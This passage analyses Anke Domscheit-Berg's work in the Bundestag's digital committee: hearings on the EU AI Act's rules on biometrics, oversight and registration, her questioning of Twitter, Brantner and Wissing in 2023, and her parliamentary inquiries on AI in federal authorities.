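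She used her first turn to question Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch. The final text banned law enforcement from using live biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions, but allowed identification from recordings, which it classed as high-risk. She asked him why both violated fundamental rights in similar ways, and whether Germany had to use its leeway to keep the promise in the coalition agreement.

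Vieth-Ditlmann saw no logical reason to treat live and retrospective identification differently, since both intimidate people and carry the same risks of abuse and discrimination. The Act did not define how much time must pass before identification counts as retrospective, so authorities might use the distinction to get around the ban, although the Act expressly forbids this. He considered the use of recordings worse in one respect, because it allows more extensive analysis, including profiles of a person's behaviour, and gives authorities a reason to store video for longer. In his view, German law at the time provided no basis for either practice.

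Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv went beyond Domscheit-Berg's question and said Germany should ban private companies from using biometric identification in public spaces, a matter the Act left to the member states. She said that video surveillance regularly tops the data protection authorities' complaint statistics and that people can hardly enforce their existing rights against it.

### The adopted Act and the German bill

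The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, did not introduce the pre-release checks that Domscheit-Berg had asked about. Providers still assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Providers of biometric systems can do so too if they follow recognised European standards, but otherwise need an outside body to assess them. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that product law already requires. At the May 2024 hearing, the law professor David Roth-Isigkeit said there were hardly any cases yet for formal assessment by bodies such as TÜV.

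Foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models, do not need official approval either. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can examine models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine their developers. This is closer to the supervision Hacker described than to the prior approval Altman proposed and Muller endorsed.

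The Act also kept the national security exemption, which covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrower than its critics had feared, because a system that the police also use in ordinary investigations must comply. But the Act does not define national security, so Muller's objection still has some force.

Muller was only half right about registration. High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control do go into the EU database, but in a section closed to the public. Supervisory authorities can see the entries, but journalists and most members of parliament cannot. The Act therefore does little about the secrecy Domscheit-Berg had complained about. It also does not create the register of all public-sector AI that Angela Müller wanted, since authorities have to register only high-risk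 systems.

Müller's other demands were more successful. Public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, and consumer associations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act. Member states may also pass stricter laws on biometric identification, so the Bundestag could still do what Domscheit-Berg asked for in 2024.

The Act left each country to choose its supervisory authorities, a question that took up much of the May 2024 hearing. Ehrig and Robert Kilian of the KI Bundesverband favoured the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates telecommunications and energy. Glauner wanted specialist authorities to supervise AI in their own sectors. He opposed giving the task to data protection authorities because he thought this would make Germany less competitive. Roth-Isigkeit considered a strong federal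 authority almost unavoidable. He warned that the constitution did not allow a central federal office to share supervision with state authorities, as some other experts had suggested.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and Germany missed the deadline. The Bundestag did not hear experts on the implementing bill until 23 March 2026, a year after Domscheit-Berg left parliament. The bill gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency.

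The EU's AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Under that proposal, the rules on assessment and registration that Domscheit-Berg had asked about could take effect more than two and a half years after she left the Bundestag.

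## Questioning ministers, opening sessions and sending inquiries

Outside public hearings, committee members questioned ministers, officials and sometimes companies in ordinary sessions. Domscheit-Berg usually asked short factual questions, often yes-or-no ones, and accepted a written reply if the person questioned did not have the answer. This suited her short speaking time and worked well for established facts, but it could not produce an answer when the government had not yet reached a decision.

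### Twitter, February 2023

On 8 February 2023, Ronan Costello, Twitter's head of government affairs for Europe, joined the committee by video. Elon Musk had bought the company the previous October and dismissed about half its staff. Members wanted to know how Twitter would still comply with the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), the German law on removing illegal posts, and with the Digital Services Act, which was about to replace it.

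According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 29. Sitzung* (2023), Domscheit-Berg asked how many people Twitter employed in Germany. Costello did not know. She then asked how many German-speaking moderators it had, where they worked and who employed them. He referred her to a report on the second half of 2022, but she wanted figures for 2023 because the dismissals had taken effect in January. Costello replied that the team handling NetzDG complaints had more than 150 people, according to the report, and that the dismissals had not affected its work. She said she could not imagine how a company could dismiss half its staff without any effect.

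She then asked about a complaint by the trade union Verdi, which was helping Twitter's German staff set up a works council. Verdi said the company was not cooperating at all. Costello said this was outside his field and agreed to pass it on. She also asked what evidence Musk had for blaming activist groups for a fall in advertising. Costello said he could not speak for Musk.

In the second round, she asked whether the content moderation council that Musk had announced in October existed yet. Musk had said that Twitter would make no major decisions on moderation or on restoring accounts before the council met. Costello replied that it did not exist and that he could not say when it would, because that was up to Musk. Earlier in the session, he had told Tabea Rößner that Musk had set conditions for an amnesty for suspended accounts, so Twitter seems to have made the kind of decision that Musk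 had said would wait for the council.

She also asked how Twitter would stop organised right-wing extremists from misusing Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to misleading posts. Costello said the notes were for everyday misinformation, and Twitter itself would continue to deal with illegal content and manipulation. She accepted this answer. Costello had no date for removing the old verification ticks and was not sure whether Twitter had restored a suicide-prevention feature.

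Her last question was whether Twitter would keep a legal representative in Germany once the NetzDG no longer required one. Lawyers had complained that they could reach the company only through that representative. Costello talked about his contacts with the authorities and about the takeover. Her time ran out as she pointed out that she had not asked about the takeover.

He gave a clear answer on only two of the nine subjects she raised. Other members also got few clear answers. Jens Zimmermann of the SPD called one of Costello's replies a bad joke. Rößner said the committee's secretariat would collect the open questions and send them to Twitter.

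In the closed part of the session, Alexander Schäfer of the justice ministry told other members that a Munich law firm was still Twitter's legal representative, and that the ministry was examining whether a planned law against digital violence could preserve the requirement to have one.

### The request of 1 March 2023

On 8 February the digital committee voted to open two items to the public, a report on network fees on 1 March and a visit by the health minister, Karl Lauterbach, on 15 March.

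The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2023) records that at the start of the session on 1 March, Domscheit-Berg asked the committee to admit the public to the whole session and to two items planned for the next one. The two items were government reports on the new broadband funding programme and on the negotiations over generative AI in the AI Act. The committee voted on her requests separately and rejected them all by majority.

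The transcript is otherwise verbatim but only summarises this episode. The summary includes no arguments for or against, no count and no breakdown by party, so readers cannot tell whether anyone outside The Left supported her.

Her request would have changed little about the session of 1 March. The item on network fees was already public, and the only other substantial debate was about a planned data institute. The AI report was more important because the EU was still negotiating the law. One possible reason to keep it closed was that officials can speak more freely about a negotiating position when other governments are not listening, but people in Germany had an interest in knowing what their government was asking for.

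In this term the Bundestag published transcripts that include closed debates word for word, but the public could not follow those debates live or respond to them straight away.

The committee opened more of its AI debates to the public later that year. In November it agreed to discuss the London AI Safety Summit and a CDU/CSU motion on the AI Act in public, and in December it did the same for the outcome of the AI Act negotiations. There is no evidence that her request in March led to these decisions.

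In the public item on 1 March, she corrected an official. Large telecoms companies wanted online services with heavy traffic, such as Netflix, to help pay for the networks, and the European Commission had just opened a consultation on the idea. Stefan Schnorr, a state secretary at the digital ministry, told the committee that the Federal Network Agency had not yet taken a position, presumably because it was waiting for the government's. Domscheit-Berg objected that the agency was independent and asked whether the ministry was influencing it. Schnorr apologised for his wording and said that the agency was independent when it ruled on net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all traffic equally, and that it was itself very sceptical of the proposed fee.

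She then argued that Netflix viewers cause the traffic and already pay their network operators for it. Schnorr agreed entirely, and compared the fee to making BMW, Audi and Mercedes pay for motorways. When she asked which ministries disagreed, he said he knew of none, but that the government had not yet agreed on a position. Nearly everyone in the room was sceptical of the fee, so she had little to argue against.

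### The motion on the AI Act, November 2023

On 8 November 2023 the digital committee, as lead committee, publicly debated The Left's motion "Regulating artificial intelligence sustainably and in a socially just way", which called for the Bundestag to adopt an Article 23 statement on the AI Act. Felix Reda had recommended the same kind of statement on chat control. Petra Sitte was the motion's first signatory and Domscheit-Berg its second, and only Sitte spoke for it.

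According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 48. Sitzung* (2023), Sitte accused the government of defending the internal market in the negotiations better than it defended fundamental rights, democracy or the environment. She named four central demands:

- a supervisory authority should check high-risk systems before they go on the market;
- foundation models and general-purpose AI should count as high-risk;
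- nobody should use biometric systems to identify or categorise people, which included emotion recognition;
- the rules should take account of the climate and the environment.

The other members' replies show that the motion also covered labelling, understandable explanations of AI decisions, copyright, training, and a German supervisory authority with its own budget.

Sitte used all three of her minutes for a statement, as was usual in the research committee, leaving no time for the government's replies. The chair, Anna Kassautzki, gave the economics ministry two minutes at the end instead.

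| Fraktion | Main argument | Position on the motion |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | The government was neglecting fundamental rights and the environment | For |
| SPD | Right on transparency, labelling and training, but not fully thought through | Against |
| CDU/CSU | Only bans and regulation; risk depends on how people use a system | Against |
| Greens | Right on facial recognition and training, but too strict on foundation models | Against |
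| FDP | Hostile to technology; would drive AI development out of Europe | Against |
| AfD | Overregulation that would burden small firms and start-ups | Against |

All five other parliamentary groups voted to recommend that the plenary reject the motion, though the debate had shown more agreement with The Left than the vote suggests. Rößner said the Greens largely agreed with the motion on banning facial recognition in public spaces and emotion recognition, and had long wanted a register of AI in public administration. But the committee voted on the motion as a whole, and the governing parties had agreed to vote together.

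The demand on foundation models drew the most criticism. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU argued that it contradicted the logic of the AI Act, which assesses particular uses. Rößner's objection carried more weight because she shared many of The Left's aims. She wanted a solution that could adapt more easily to future models. Sandra Wachter's argument about inherited defects at the May hearing is a good reason to impose some duties on every foundation model, but not to classify them all as high-risk.

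Kemmer also defended some uses of emotion recognition and mentioned a project with autistic children in southern Germany. A month later, EU negotiators agreed to ban emotion recognition at work and in education, a narrower ban than The Left wanted.

The Left wanted the government to choose a supervisory authority and set aside money immediately. Parsa Marvi of the SPD preferred to wait until the final text showed what the authority would have to do. Waiting was reasonable at the time, but The Left's position looks better in hindsight because Germany later missed the deadline for naming its authorities.

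Anna Christmann, who answered for the economics ministry, said Germany still wanted EU law to rule out live biometric identification in public spaces. The government had not yet settled its position on identification from recordings. This only partly answered Sitte's question, which was whether such identification broke the coalition agreement.

### Two ministries in one afternoon, December 2023

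On 13 December, Domscheit-Berg had ninety seconds under the new rule for non-attached members to question Franziska Brantner, a parliamentary state secretary at the economics ministry, about the AI Act. The Bundestag transcript records three questions.

Domscheit-Berg asked whether the government intended to set stricter limits on live facial recognition than the Act did. Brantner said it was too early to tell. Domscheit-Berg also asked which laws would cover military AI, which the Act left out, and when they would come. Brantner said she had little information yet on this part of the deal, and would not confirm that the exemption existed until she had seen the wording. Domscheit-Berg replied that every draft had contained it, and called Brantner's response "really a no-answer". Finally, she asked whether the government planned a public register of all AI used by the state or only of high-risk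 systems. Brantner said this would depend on the final text.

Brantner had a fair excuse, as negotiators had reached the deal only five days earlier and the government did not have the full text. In the next round, Armand Zorn of the SPD, a governing party, asked about stricter biometric rules and was also told it was too early. But the question about military AI did not depend on the details of the text. If the Act was not going to cover it, the government could have said whether it planned its own rules.

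Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs and transport, arrived later. Domscheit-Berg had two minutes to question him, while the other parties had five minutes each. She first said that his ministry had announced in June 2022 that the minimum internet speed would rise from 10 to at least 15 megabits per second in mid-2023, and asked whether the increase would come in 2024. Wissing promised a written answer.

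She then turned to open-source software, which the government's digital strategy relied on to reduce dependence on suppliers. But according to the ministry's answer to one of her inquiries, only 0.5 per cent of its software development contracts were for open source. Wissing said he wanted to increase the share but, when she asked, said he had "no concrete target".

Her third question was about data centres, which the federal government had been trying to consolidate since 2015. She said that Wissing's ministry was instead increasing its number from seven in 2019 to eleven by 2027. Only one of its ten current centres ran entirely on green electricity, and all ten used refrigerants that harm the climate. She asked when the ministry would apply its sustainability goals to itself.

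Wissing asked where she had found these figures, which came from his ministry's answer to another of her inquiries. He could not respond in detail and asked her to email him. The committee asked the ministry for a supplementary report by the first week of January.

In two minutes she obtained two promises of a written reply and an admission that the ministry had no target for open source. She had relied on her inquiries to prepare the second and third questions. Her party had sent those inquiries before it lost its Fraktion status and, with it, the right to table them alone.

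### The inquiry on AI in federal authorities

An earlier inquiry had found 86 uses of AI in federal authorities. When Domscheit-Berg asked again in 2023, the government reported more than 100 systems in 13 ministries and their agencies. The increase may not all be new technology, because the total also depends on what each authority counts as AI. The government also admitted that it had not yet set up a planned body for assessing algorithms.

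At the May 2023 hearing, Domscheit-Berg raised the government's secrecy about AI in the security authorities. The government justified this secrecy by citing the welfare of the state (Staatswohl).

The Basic Law limits such refusals. The Federal Constitutional Court has held that it gives members the right to question the government and, in principle, to receive an answer. The government can withhold information that would endanger the state's welfare, but it must give reasons that members can follow. The court has also held that the Bundestag shares responsibility for the state's welfare, so the government must normally consider whether it can give members sensitive information in classified form.

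In December 2022, a court ruled that the interior ministry had violated a Bundestag member's rights by refusing to say how many employees of the domestic intelligence service had been abroad on duty in recent years.

Details of security authorities' AI could be more sensitive than a staffing figure. If suspects know which tool the police use and what it can detect, they may be able to avoid it, and foreign intelligence services can combine several answers that are harmless on their own into something useful. This is a good argument for withholding the names and capabilities of particular systems, at least from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding the total number of systems or the number whose risks an authority has assessed. The refusal was therefore probably too broad, though only the court could have decided this.

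An inquiry also covers only one point in time, so to keep its information up to date, The Left had to ask again and rely on every ministry to count in the same way. The public register Domscheit-Berg raised with Brantner would have made much of this unnecessary for the authorities it covered.

### The results she claims

In her 2025 heise online interview, Domscheit-Berg said that government staff had repeatedly praised the quality of her inquiries. She conceded that an opposition politician cannot claim to have passed a particular law, but said her years of persistent questioning had "certainly contributed" to better reporting on the sustainability of federal IT and to funding for repair cafés, where volunteers help people mend broken things. She also cited her finding on open source.

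The finding on open source has the best support, but it is unclear what the figure covers. In the interview she said that the coalition had promised to commission software as open source as a rule, and that she had found through her inquiries that this happened in only 0.5 per cent of cases. When she questioned Wissing in December 2023, she used the same figure for his ministry alone and gave a total volume of 22 million, presumably euros. If the percentage refers to the value of the contracts, the ministry's open-source orders came to about €110,000.

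Both statements could be true if the share across the government was similar, but her exchange with Wissing supports only the narrower one. He did not dispute the figure, though he may not have known it. The inquiry uncovered a problem but did not solve it. Wissing wanted to increase the share but set no target, so he committed himself to very little.

There is some evidence that Domscheit-Berg played a part in the reporting on sustainable IT. She told Wissing that she had put her questions on data centres to the whole federal government. His ministry's answer contained figures on electricity and refrigerants, so her inquiry at least made the ministry disclose them to parliament. Regular questions of this kind may well encourage ministries to keep better records. But she claimed that the government's reporting had improved, and a reply to a member's inquiry does not show that. Evidence for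 her claim would be a change in the government's own reports, ideally with a document linking it to her questions.

Her claim about repair cafés is the weakest of the three. In the interview she gave no evidence for it, such as an inquiry, motion or budget decision connecting her to the funding. She may have helped draw attention to the idea, but the governing majority decided the federal budget, and other politicians and the repair movement could also have persuaded it.
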